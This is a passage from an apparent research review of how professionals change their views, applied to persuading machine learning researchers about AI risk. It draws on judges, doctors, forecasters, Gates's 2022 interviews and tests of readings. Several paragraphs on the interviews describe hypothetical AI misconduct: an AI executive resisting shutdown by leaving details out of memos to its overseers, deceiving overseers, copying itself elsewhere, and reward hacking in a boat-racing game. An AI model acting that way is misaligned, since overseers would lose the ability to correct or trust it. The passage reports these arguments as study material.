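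A reviewer can also recommend a laureate's paper for publication because they think it deserves a hearing, yet still doubt its conclusion. The experiment on economists is closer to persuasion in this respect, because it measured whether participants agreed.

### Why judges ignored the parties and reviewers noticed the names

Names influenced economists and reviewers in their own fields, but the identity of the parties hardly influenced judges in theirs. One likely reason is that each profession trains people to ignore different things. Lawyers learn early that a law applies to everyone, so a judge who favours one side for its politics has plainly made a mistake. Scientists have no equally strict rule about authors. They can't read every paper, so they use names to decide which to read, and the habit carries over into how they judge the papers.

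Names are also better evidence than a defendant's politics. A scientist's record gives some indication of whether their next paper will be sound, while the politics of the people who left the water containers had nothing to do with what "debris" meant. A name deserves less weight the better the reader can judge the work directly, so reviewers with the whole paper should need it less than someone who sees only a title.

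Some scientific fields hide authors' names from reviewers instead of training reviewers to ignore them. WSDM switched to double-blind review in 2018. So did the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, according to Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022). Machine learning researchers therefore often judge each other's papers without knowing who wrote them, but they usually come across arguments about AI risk in talks, essays and open letters, with the names attached.

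An author's reputation probably matters more when the quality of an argument is hard to judge. Reviewers often disagree about ordinary computer science papers, and an argument about machines that don't yet exist leaves even more room for reputation to influence them. Researchers may give a fair hearing to a case from a respected colleague that they would dismiss from an unknown philosopher. This could help explain why researchers in the pilot study of readings on AI risk tended to prefer texts by their peers, although those texts may simply have been better.

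An argument's history can also count against it. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) found that novice conference reviewers were biased against papers they knew another venue had rejected. A young researcher who has heard that senior colleagues dismissed the case for AI risk years ago may likewise think less of it before reading it.

People may be less influenced by a name once they have formed their own opinion. At WSDM, the reviewers who had not seen the authors' names learned them before the final discussion. They changed 41 scores, compared with 32 for the reviewers who had known the names from the start, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence because few reviewers in either group changed a score, but it suggests that someone who wants a researcher to judge an argument about AI risk on its merits should show them the text before saying who wrote it.

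## Field trials and historical records: how other professions changed their views

The experiments on judges, economists and reviewers mostly measured a single judgement. Convincing a profession takes longer and happens at work, among colleagues. Medical researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials on changing what doctors do. The evidence on weather forecasters and the history of science consists of surveys and publication records, which can show that opinions changed but are much worse at showing why.

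### Changing what doctors do

Doctors often lag behind the research. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 30 to 40% of patients do not get the treatment that research supports. Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed several ways to get doctors to follow the research. Three resemble methods that campaigners have tried, or could try, with machine learning researchers.

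In an educational outreach visit, a trained person from outside the practice meets doctors at their workplace and talks them through the evidence, sometimes with figures on their prescribing. Local opinion leaders are respected doctors who promote a treatment or test among their colleagues. In audit and feedback, someone compares doctors' records with a professional standard and shows them the result.

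The table gives the findings of Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients*, Flodgren and colleagues, and Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, which Ivers and colleagues updated in 2026. Each improvement is how much more often doctors (and some nurses and pharmacists) followed evidence-based recommendations than a group that went without the method.

| Method | Trials behind the figure | Median improvement | Middle half of results |
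|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from a trained person | 28 | 5.6 points | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Respected local doctors | 18 | 10.8 points | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Feedback on doctors' own practice | 177 | 2.7 points | 0.0 to 8.6 |

If doctors in the control group gave the recommended drug to 50 of every 100 suitable patients, a 5.6-point improvement would mean that doctors who were visited gave it to about 56.

Visits changed prescribing by a small but consistent amount, with a median of 4.8 points and half of the results between 3.0 and 6.5. Feedback was less consistent, and at least a quarter of its results showed no improvement or a decline. Its mean effect was 6.2 points, more than twice the median, probably because a minority of trials had much larger effects. Cochrane's reviewers found that feedback tended to do more when it covered the individual rather than the team, compared doctors with the best performers,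 came with an action plan, and involved a local advocate whom the doctor already knew. Comparison with the average colleague had no clear effect. These patterns come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them.

Opinion leaders have the largest figure, but the ranking is uncertain because the trials covered different treatments and settings, most had a moderate or high risk of bias, and many combined opinion leaders with other measures. In five trials, both groups got the same other measures and only one also had an opinion leader. The median improvement in those trials was 7.1 points, and some results were slightly negative.

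Researchers usually found the opinion leaders by asking doctors which colleagues were knowledgeable, humane and good at teaching others. Flodgren and colleagues explain that this standing comes from technical skill, approachability and following the group's norms, not from a job title. So a campaigner can't create an opinion leader by getting a head of department to speak, and a researcher who gives up ordinary work to campaign on AI risk may lose the standing that made colleagues listen. The trials also reveal little about how the leaders persuaded people, so *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, calls the usefulness of the finding questionable.

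All three reviews measured behavior, such as prescriptions and test orders. Flodgren and colleagues left out trials that measured only knowledge or performance in a test, and the review of visits did the same, according to SUPPORT Summaries' *Do educational outreach visits improve health professional practice and patient outcomes?* (2016). This makes sense because patients benefit from what doctors do, and prescription records are less open to demand effects than questionnaires.

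But a prescription record doesn't show what the doctor believes. A doctor who starts prescribing the recommended drug may have found the evidence convincing, wanted to avoid looking bad beside a colleague, or agreed all along and needed a reminder. Another may accept the visitor's whole argument and keep prescribing the old drug out of habit. The change in belief could therefore be much larger or smaller than the 5.6-point change in behaviour. Some researchers do measure attitudes. Hill (2024), in *The effectiveness of evidence-based healthcare educational interventions*, found that teaching health workers to use research evidence may have a large short-term effect on their knowledge, attitudes and behaviour.

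It is also unclear how long the changes last. Most trials of visits had short follow-up, and Pinto, Heleno and colleagues (2018) still described the long-term effects as uncertain in *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*.

### Weather forecasters and climate change

Among the professions that researchers have studied, weather forecasters may be the closest parallel to machine learning researchers. They have technical training in a field close to climate science, but most don't study long-term climate change, and they have a reputation as climate sceptics. Undark (2016), a science magazine, traces this reputation to surveys of the American Meteorological Society's members and describes it as unfair.

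*Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues, 2014) reports an email survey of about 7,000 professional members of the American Meteorological Society in the winter of 2011–12. Of the 1,854 (26%) who replied, 52% thought people had caused most of the warming of the past 150 years. Another 10% thought people and nature had contributed about equally, 5% thought the causes were mostly natural, 20% thought scientists did not yet know enough to say, and 4% thought the world was not warming.

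Opinion varied widely by specialty. Among climate scientists who published mostly on climate change, 78% thought people were the main cause and 93% thought they had at least contributed. Among meteorologists who had published nothing in the past five years, the figures were 35% and 59%. When James Taylor of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank, wrote about the survey, Stenhouse called his claims "highly misleading". In Skeptical Science's *Climate Scientists and Meteorologists, Apples and Oranges*, Stenhouse explains that agreement looks low only if people who are not climate experts are included.

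Anyone measuring expert agreement on AI risk also has to choose between counting all machine learning researchers and counting only those who specialise in safety. The choice is harder for AI because many safety researchers probably chose the job out of worry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists.

Stenhouse and colleagues then tested four possible influences on members' views: expertise, political ideology, how many climate scientists they thought accepted human-caused warming, and how much conflict over the subject they saw in the society. All four helped predict how sure members were that the world was warming, whether they thought people were causing it, and how much harm they expected. Perceived consensus was the strongest predictor overall, followed by political ideology. Expertise and perceived conflict were much weaker. All the variables in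 the analysis together accounted for 37% of the variation in certainty.

Stenhouse and colleagues suggest that scientists, like the public, may form their views partly from what a relevant group of peers thinks, "rather than rationally weighing the evidence". But a forecaster who has never worked on climate models can weigh the evidence rationally by following the views of people who have.

The survey took place at a single time, so it also can't show that perceived consensus shaped members' views. Members who doubted the warming may have assumed that many climate scientists did too. The measure of expertise was also crude. It counted only degrees, recent publications and whether members named climate science as their area, so it missed the knowledge of a forecaster who read climate papers every week but never wrote one. Such a person would probably know both the evidence and how many scientists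 accepted it, and in the analysis the effect of knowing the evidence would show up as an effect of perceived consensus.

The effect of politics is harder to defend, because being conservative is not evidence about the atmosphere. It fits the finding that judges ignored politics when interpreting a law but split along political lines over the danger of global warming. It also fits an earlier survey, cited by Stenhouse and colleagues, in which about 94% of liberal members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science but only 44% of conservative members thought that warming was mostly due to people.

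The question's wording may have made expertise look less important than it was. The question covered the past 150 years, but the evidence that people caused the warming is much stronger for the past 50, and experts were the people most likely to know this. Six respondents wrote in to say that they would have answered differently about the shorter period.

Even so, 22% of the most expert group did not say that warming was mostly human-caused. Stenhouse and colleagues conclude that it would be inaccurate, and probably insulting, to treat everyone outside the majority as needing education. They also expect short information campaigns to have little effect, since even having a doctorate was associated with only a modest difference in views.

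Members who saw more conflict within the society were less sure that the world was warming. Stenhouse and colleagues suspect that people caught between committed partisans moderate their views to avoid the conflict. But doubters could also have noticed more conflict because they were involved in it. If Stenhouse and colleagues are right, public quarrels over AI risk would push some researchers towards a cautious middle position without changing anyone's assessment of the arguments.

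### Programmes for forecasters

George Mason University, where Stenhouse and Edward Maibach worked, has surveyed television forecasters several times. *A National Survey of Television Meteorologists about Climate Change Education* (2011) describes the second survey, which asked what materials would help forecasters talk about climate change and what the undecided and unconvinced among them thought. In results published in 2011, 82% of forecasters said that global warming was happening. The figure was about 10% higher in 2015, but the 2011 survey had asked about "global warming" and the 2015 survey asked about "climate change", using the American Meteorological Society's definition. Maibach said the team did not know whether forecasters' views had changed or the questions had improved.

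Meanwhile, several organisations, including the American Meteorological Society, were trying to help forecasters engage with climate change. The society set up a committee after some members complained that colleagues were hostile to their doubts about human-caused warming. Members of the committee and of Stenhouse's team took part in mediation workshops with forecasters. The committee aimed for respectful discussion and had no mandate to steer anyone towards a conclusion. Stenhouse and colleagues call the early results promising, but they give no figures and were describing their own work.

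Another approach was to save forecasters effort. The non-profit Climate Central's Climate Matters programme sends them ready-made graphics about their local climate. Like the outreach visits to doctors, this makes a particular action easier, and a forecaster can broadcast a graphic without having changed their mind.

The surveys can't show how much of the rise, if it was real, came from these programmes. Forecasters chose whether to attend a workshop or use the graphics, and those who did were probably already more open to the subject. Evidence of warming also kept accumulating, and forecasters who joined no programme could read about it. A fair test would offer the material to a random half of stations first and survey forecasters at all stations a year later.

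Staff turnover could explain part of the change too. Suppose that 82% of forecasters accept warming and 5% of forecasters retire each year. If 60% of the retirees and 95% of their replacements accept it, the share would rise by 1.75 points a year, or 7 points in four years, without anybody changing their mind.

### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck thought that opponents of a new scientific truth rarely change their minds, and that it becomes accepted as they gradually die and younger people grow up with it. If Planck was right, campaigners should give up on senior machine learning researchers and talk to students.

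Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested the claim that older scientists are slower to accept new ideas by studying the reception of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. They found that age was only a minor factor in which scientists accepted it. A later study of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, found that older geologists had accepted it sooner than younger ones. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) write in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that tests of the claim on revolutionary ideas have found little support for it.

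But evolution and plate tectonics both turned out to be right, and scientists of any age could see the evidence build up. These cases can't show how long older scientists resist when the evidence stays thin, or how often their resistance protects a field from a bad idea.

To study more ordinary progress, Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used a database of medical papers to define the small subfields each had worked in, then compared the change in the number of papers in those subfields after the death with the change in similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

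After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which made up for the fall within five years. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most cited 1% in medicine rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not clearly change.

The new authors were mostly outsiders, both established and new researchers, who had published little in the subfield before, rather than the star's rivals or a new generation. The stars had not been blocking people directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on federal grant panels in the five years before their deaths, and only three had edited journals. The rise was larger after the deaths of the most highly cited stars (about 13%, against 4% for the others). Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been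 reluctant to challenge a dominant figure.

This supports a weaker claim than Planck's. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, not opinions, and the newcomers' work mostly added new ideas without overturning the old ones. A prominent scientist can apparently influence which questions other people work on, even if nobody's beliefs change. In machine learning, a famous sceptic might discourage people from starting work on AI risk, and a famous safety researcher might discourage outsiders from proposing a different account of the danger. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields that organise collaboration differently from the life sciences, and machine learning, with its large company teams, may be such a field.

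### Where the parallels with machine learning break down

In the medical trials, researchers had already decided which drug or test the evidence supported, so they counted any movement towards it as an improvement. The forecasters had no official guideline, but they could look to a neighbouring field in which 93% of the most active researchers agreed that people had contributed to the warming. Machine learning researchers have neither a guideline on AI risk nor a neighbouring field with comparable agreement and evidence, so a trial of visits to AI laboratories could show that researchers had become more worried but not that their judgement had improved.

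The trials mostly involved small changes to doctors' practice, such as prescribing one drug instead of another, which left their jobs and most of their working habits intact. An AI company's researchers may hold shares in it, and taking catastrophe seriously could mean delaying their product or leaving the company. People at safety organisations have a smaller but similar problem, because their salaries depend on the danger being real. The medical results are therefore a better guide to modest requests, such as running one more safety test before releasing a model, than to requests that would upend someone's career.

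Machine learning also has many newcomers. Suppose that a field grows by 20% a year and nobody leaves. After four years, just over half of its members will have joined since the start, and the field's average opinion will depend more on who came in than on who changed their mind. We can therefore learn little about persuasion in such a field by comparing two surveys of different people, unless the surveys record how long each person has been in it.

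The field's growth also makes it harder to copy the opinion-leader trials. Flodgren and colleagues point out that a leader's influence may not last, so researchers may have to identify leaders again later, and that different subjects may need different leaders. The doctors in those trials mostly worked in a hospital or practice where colleagues knew whose judgement they trusted. A doctoral student who entered machine learning two years ago may take their view of AI risk from a supervisor, other students or strangers on social media, and a campaigner would have to find out which.

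## Interviews: what machine learning researchers said when given the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held 97 video interviews with machine learning researchers. They are the largest record of such researchers responding to the case for AI risk in conversation. ChatGPT came out that November, so the interviews show how researchers reasoned when the obvious example of a capable system was GPT-3, an earlier text generator from OpenAI.

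According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from researchers who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The other five were recommended. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI risk, to avoid attracting people with strong views on it. But Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thinks that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had spare time or wanted the money. Such people may also be more willing than their colleagues to consider a strange idea, or more polite about it. Of the 97 interviewees, 38 were doctoral students and only three were full professors.

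### How the conversations went

Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with general questions about the benefits and risks of AI and what the world would look like in 50 years, which most interviewees had not thought about. Gates then described an AI that could do any present-day job, including a chief executive's, and asked whether it would ever exist and when. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said it would, and 30 said it would not. Nine of those 30 also gave a date.

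Two arguments about this imaginary chief executive followed. In the alignment argument, its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. According to the argument, nobody knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so it will do something its owner didn't intend, which is dangerous. In *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, a talk to Stanford computer scientists, Gates (2022) illustrated the problem with a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded an AI for points, and it went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race.

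In the instrumental argument, the AI chief executive takes steps to stay on because its plans fail whenever someone shuts it down, not because it has a will to live. For instance, if people must approve its plans after reading a one-page memo, it can leave out anything that might make them refuse. This is the instrumental convergence that Field asked about.

Gates also argued back during the interviews. In one published transcript, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist thought general AI very unlikely with present methods, because any curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first. Gates replied that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI kept getting unexpectedly good results. The neuroscientist accepted that this might continue but remained sceptical, and admitted that not wanting to do that kind of work might be biasing the answer.

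The neuroscientist then "completely" agreed with the alignment argument, but mainly because they doubted that a society or a company could ever agree on what to tell the machine to do, which was not Gates's reason. Earlier in the conversation, the neuroscientist had named climate change, pandemics and nuclear war as more likely causes of social collapse than AI. A count based only on the answer about alignment would include this interview as a success, even though the neuroscientist still thought the technology was distant and other dangers were greater.

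### Split verdicts

The project team later read the transcripts and labelled the answers.

| | Alignment argument | Instrumental argument |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees with a recorded response | 95 | 91 |
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Must have done both | at least 18 | at least 15 |

In most comparisons, the team counted anyone who had ever called an argument valid as accepting it. By that rule, 58% accepted the alignment argument and 60% accepted the instrumental one. If the team had instead counted anyone who had ever called an argument invalid as rejecting it, the share accepting would have been at most 39% for the alignment argument and at most 44% for the instrumental one. People who said both may have changed their minds, or accepted part of an argument and rejected the rest.

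In the June 2022 talk, before the team had finished counting, Gates said interviewees had been much less willing to agree with the instrumental argument than with the alignment one. The counts don't support this, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on an interviewer's impressions.

Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment, the field that works on the problem. Researchers who had heard of the field were only slightly more likely to accept the argument. Researchers could evidently follow the reasoning the first time they heard it, and lack of background explains little of the disagreement.

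### The objections

Many interviewees thought that ordinary progress in AI would solve the alignment problem, or that testing would catch failures before release. Companies have a strong reason to solve alignment, since nobody would buy an AI executive that misread its instructions, and they could learn from the mistakes of weak systems long before they built powerful ones. Gates doubted that commercial incentives would be enough to produce systems that respect human values, which are hard to specify and change over time. Gates also argued that trial and error fails if a flawed system resists correction. The disagreement depends on whether dangerous flaws will show up while people can still fix them.

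Others replied that people have alignment problems too, and that societies cope with powerful people and companies whose aims conflict with everyone else's through laws, competition and elections. Gates answered that most people have little power, that people resemble each other far more than they would resemble an AI, and that we get to design AI systems. The last point could equally favour the sceptic, because we can't redesign a person who turns out to be dangerous.

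The most common objections to the instrumental argument were that designers would not write a loss function (the formula that scores a system's performance during training) that led to such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. The strongest form of the objection is that the argument describes what a single-minded planner would do without showing that anyone will build one. A program that answers a question and then stops has no plans that a shutdown would interrupt. But companies may well want an AI executive that pursues plans for months, so the dispute is partly about which products they will make.

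Gates liked the idea of oversight but thought an AI that reasoned better than its overseers could deceive them. A sceptic can reply that checking a plan is often easier than making one, and that several AI systems could report on each other. When interviewees said they would simply switch the machine off, Gates replied that it might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere. Gates conceded that AI systems of the time did nothing like this, and attributed that to their poor reasoning.

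Gates was most sympathetic to the objection that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s could have done little useful work without knowing about deep learning, the layered neural networks behind today's AI. How much this justifies waiting depends on when general AI will arrive. Most interviewees who thought it would never arrive said they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Some argued that human creativity was special or that intelligence needs a body. Gates answered that evolution had produced human intelligence, so engineers might produce it too.

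Another 17 interviewees said that misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and 11 thought that other large-scale risks were more dangerous. These interviewees disagreed about how high a priority AI risk should be, but someone could hold either view and still accept both arguments.

### Five months later

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said that it had caused them to take a new action at work. A 95% response rate suggests that few people resented the conversation. The results don't show how much it persuaded them, for several reasons:

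- Nobody asked whether the effect was to make people more worried or less. Someone who had found the arguments weaker than expected could truthfully answer yes.
- Gates did not measure beliefs about the two arguments before presenting them, so the 58% who accepted the alignment argument include an unknown number who already agreed with it.
- There was no control group. New AI systems came out in April and May 2022, and researchers might have changed their views over those months without an interview.
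- One person did most of the labelling and Gates helped, both knowing what the study was about. The team did not check all the labels, and says that the process was somewhat haphazard.

Among the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with 60% of the other 35. The interviews may have changed sceptics' minds the most, or sceptics may simply have enjoyed thinking about a new problem. The pattern was reversed for new actions, which 19% of those who had accepted the argument and 9% of the others reported, but this was only 12 people in total.

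Gates also skipped some questions with sceptics to avoid frustrating them. The team recorded whether interviewees would work on alignment for only 55 people. Of these, 13 were potentially interested, which is 24% of those with an answer but 13% of all interviewees. Similarly, 24 of the 58 people (41%) with a recorded answer to "Have you changed your mind on anything?" said yes, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

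### Who was interested, and what the rest would need

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for ways to predict which researchers would respond well. Believing that general AI will happen was nearly a requirement. None of those who ruled it out said they were interested in alignment research, but about three quarters of them had no recorded answer on whether they were.

Acceptance of both arguments was also more common at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. This was one of the strongest of many correlations the team tried, and they did not adjust for the number, so some would look strong by chance. The evidence on research specialty is equally weak. About 57% of computer vision specialists did not accept the alignment argument, compared with 30% of specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning researchers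 may have seen more failures like the boat's, which could explain the difference, but each group had only about 20 people.

No characteristic that Gates could have known beforehand reliably predicted a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their minds (a correlation of 0.49). Because people gave both answers to the same interviewer, politeness could explain some of the correlation.

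Expressing interest in alignment research did not predict action either. None of the 13 potentially interested people later reported doing anything new at work, and all 12 who did had either said no to alignment research or had no recorded answer. With such small numbers, chance alone would produce this result about 15% of the time. Still, expressions of interest may be a poor way for campaigners to identify who will act.

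People who were not interested often said the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other skills and priorities. Some said they would need to see examples of alignment problems or instrumental behaviour in current systems. Others felt too far from the forefront of AI to contribute. Nearly all potentially interested people wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or an incentive. Gates mentions a researcher who had tried long-term safety work and found it depressing without colleagues who shared the concern.

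The researchers' answers suggest two obstacles. An example from a current system could persuade researchers who doubt the argument, while those who accept it may be waiting for a problem that fits their skills. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates adds that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects how open the conversation is, and suspects that interviewers have to be part of the researchers' community to some extent. The interviews can't test this suspicion because Gates conducted all of them.

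Arkose, a non-profit that Gates founded, later tried to address the second obstacle. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals, explaining catastrophic risks and suggesting research and jobs related to their expertise. About half gave feedback right after the call, and 78% of those, or about 41% of everyone who had a call, said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Arkose chose many of the people it contacted because they seemed likely to benefit, and only 2.3% responded, so most people who had calls were probably already open to the subject. Arkose closed for lack of funding. A similar group could measure its effect by asking a random half of the people who want a call to wait six months, then comparing what the two halves had done.

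### Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students. The count includes short chats, talks and discussions beside a conference poster. Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at Tübingen, found people more open than he had expected. They usually worried more about deliberate misuse than about unintended behaviour, and many assumed that AI is just a tool that will do what we want.

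People took Hobbhahn less seriously when he started with extinction. He did better when he started with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network, and when he sent academic papers instead of blog posts. One reader objected that not mentioning extinction would leave people confused about what AI safety is for. Hobbhahn replied that he often did discuss it, but only after about 30 minutes of conversation.

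The objection shows why his advice is hard to judge. A researcher who agrees that neural networks are too opaque has accepted something that many people with no fear of extinction also believe. A related problem Hobbhahn noticed was that many researchers preferred to call their existing work safety research instead of changing it. They knew they could lose publications and jobs by moving into a small field that some colleagues did not take seriously.

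Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some people worry. This made him more willing to engage with criticism, because he no longer assumed his own view was right. People responded better, though they rarely changed what they did even when they agreed. In a later comment, after a year of talking more to lawmakers and journalists, he guessed that fewer than one in ten made a meaningful change.

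He reports impressions, without counts or a comparison group. He says the conversations became easier over the years, but that this could be because his explanations improved, his status rose, his standards fell or AI became more impressive. He also found postdoctoral researchers and professors the most dismissive, but had spoken to only a handful of them. In Gates's interviews, researchers who accepted both arguments tended to be more highly cited than those who didn't. Both samples are too selective to show whether senior researchers are harder to persuade.

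### Company and university researchers in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked about AI that does AI research and so helps to build its own successors, which some expect to cause runaway progress. They did not present a case for worrying, so the interviews can't show what persuaded the researchers to hold their views.

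Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would speed up every other danger, or that society would be too slow to adapt. But in 16 interviews people also doubted, on technical grounds, that progress would become explosive. These results can't be generalized to the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The rest had mostly written papers on related subjects or presented at relevant workshops.

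The clearest contrast was between universities and the companies that build the most capable AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the company researchers said colleagues regularly discussed the subject, and one said their leaders encouraged these discussions. A doctoral student said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture.

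Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company staff said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Some pointed out that believers leave universities to join these companies, and sceptics noted that the companies have investors to impress. The fear of ridicule fits the theory of identity-protective cognition, but the other explanations would produce the same pattern. The 2023 Expert Survey found no such divide over extinction risk, so the one in the interviews may be limited to the few leading companies, or may be more about the speed of progress than its dangers.

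Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds, and 22 of the 25 interviewees discussed this or named milestones to watch for. The most common answers were about programming ability, including how long a task an AI could complete on its own. One professor gave the example of a system that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Such evidence would help test the claim about AI capability, but not whether people will remain in charge.

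Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher who let Gates publish his 2022 interview under his name, was confident in September 2025 that people are in charge. "Programs are not in charge, they're programs," he said on a podcast from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2025).

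## Tests of AI risk readings and talks

Every researcher Gates interviewed heard much the same arguments from the same person, so the interviews can't show whether a different version of the arguments would have persuaded more of them. Testing several texts can show this, and two small studies have done so with machine learning researchers. Larger studies have tested messages about AI risk on the public.

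### Eight readings rated by researchers

In 2022, Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 machine learning researchers read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They chose the researchers at random from people who had published at three leading conferences in 2021. Everyone went through all eight in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table ranks the introductions by the three ratings combined.

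| Place | Author | What the researchers read or watched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Essays on how AI systems change in kind as they grow |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates | A talk about the 2022 interviews |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman | An essay asking language-processing researchers to engage with safety |
| 4–5 | John Schulman | Replies to common arguments about alignment |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell | A short essay on the dangers of very capable AI |
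| 6 | Paul Christiano | A talk on current alignment research |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | An essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | A talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written for them by other machine learning researchers. They say Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith are popular in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes. The researchers liked those three writers' work least, so the movement's own favourites would have been a poor choice for this audience.

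In their comments, respondents repeatedly criticized philosophical arguments and the emphasis on fear and human extinction. They found some of the material speculative, and wanted evidence and more from AI researchers.

Respondents found Cotra's essay about as informative as Schulman's and Russell's, but they agreed with it less. They apparently learned something from it without accepting its conclusion, which the deficit model would not predict.

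Cotra's argument may work better on other people. Noah Wilson gave members of the public a three-minute article based on Cotra's analogy of a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The pilot was also small, and asking people whether a text made them more concerned encourages them to say yes.

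The eight readings differed in author, subject, length and format, so the ranking can't show which of these mattered. Their order was also fixed, and someone who reads Carlsmith's argument after hours of related material may judge it differently from someone who reads it first. The respondents knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. Gates doubts that this helped the talk much, since people criticised it freely.

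### Liking a text and being persuaded by it

Steinhardt's winning essays contain little argument for AI risk. The researchers read only the first few in the series, which are mostly about how larger systems behave unexpectedly and barely cover alignment. One reader of the results guessed that a typical researcher would finish the essays and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a research field and hear the basic arguments. Nobody had the data to check this guess.

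There is a reasonable case for starting gently, because a researcher who begins to think about how AI systems change as they grow might come to worry about AI risk on their own, or be more open to the concerns a few months later. Gates and Burns could have tested this by asking the same people again after six months, as Gates did with the interviewees.

Another reader found this defence alarming, because leading people towards a conclusion by small, agreeable steps works just as well if the conclusion is false. This reader thought campaigners should choose arguments because they are true, not because they are convincing. The defender of the gentle approach replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that sceptics were welcome to use the same method on people who worry about AI. The defender also thought that drawing attention to a topic leaves people freer to disagree than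 pressing a conclusion on them does.

The reply is right that campaigners have to choose some order and tone, and that doing so isn't dishonest. But a choice of topic can also mislead. Someone who spends six months reading about ways AI could go wrong, and no time on how engineers catch faults, will have lopsided evidence even if every item is accurate. The pilot also included no sceptical text, so it can't show whether the researchers would have rated a good case against AI risk above all eight.

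Another suggestion was to repeat the study with the authors' names swapped, so that Cotra's essay, for example, would appear under the name of a famous machine learning researcher. Complaints that a text is "speculative" or "philosophical" may partly be reactions to who wrote it. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but expected to lack the money, time and access to researchers to run the test, and the team never ran it. In the finance experiment with Vernon Smith's paper, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name and 48% when they saw no name. If names matter as much here, about 54 readers per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could also leave the name off instead of swapping it, which would avoid deceiving anyone.

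### Field's randomised test

Field randomly assigned readings and measured opinions before and after, which Gates and Burns had not done. Three of the four readings were warnings. Russell's summarised the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. An essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy was mostly about the dangers of other technologies. An excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described dramatic near-term AI progress. The control group read the fourth, the WIRED story.

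Participants rated nine statements before and after the reading, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used the language model Claude to help extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, and based the statements on the most common ones. The statements included "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", as well as claims that existing methods can produce AGI and that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

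After the readings, participants were slightly less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned. These shifts were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Participants found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. One respondent objected to a reading that extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another saw only the usual dramatic storytelling without evidence. Both objections resembled complaints in the pilot.

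Field suggests that the experts' worldviews are hard to change and that people may be defensive about them. But a test this small would probably have detected no effect even if the readings had worked fairly well.

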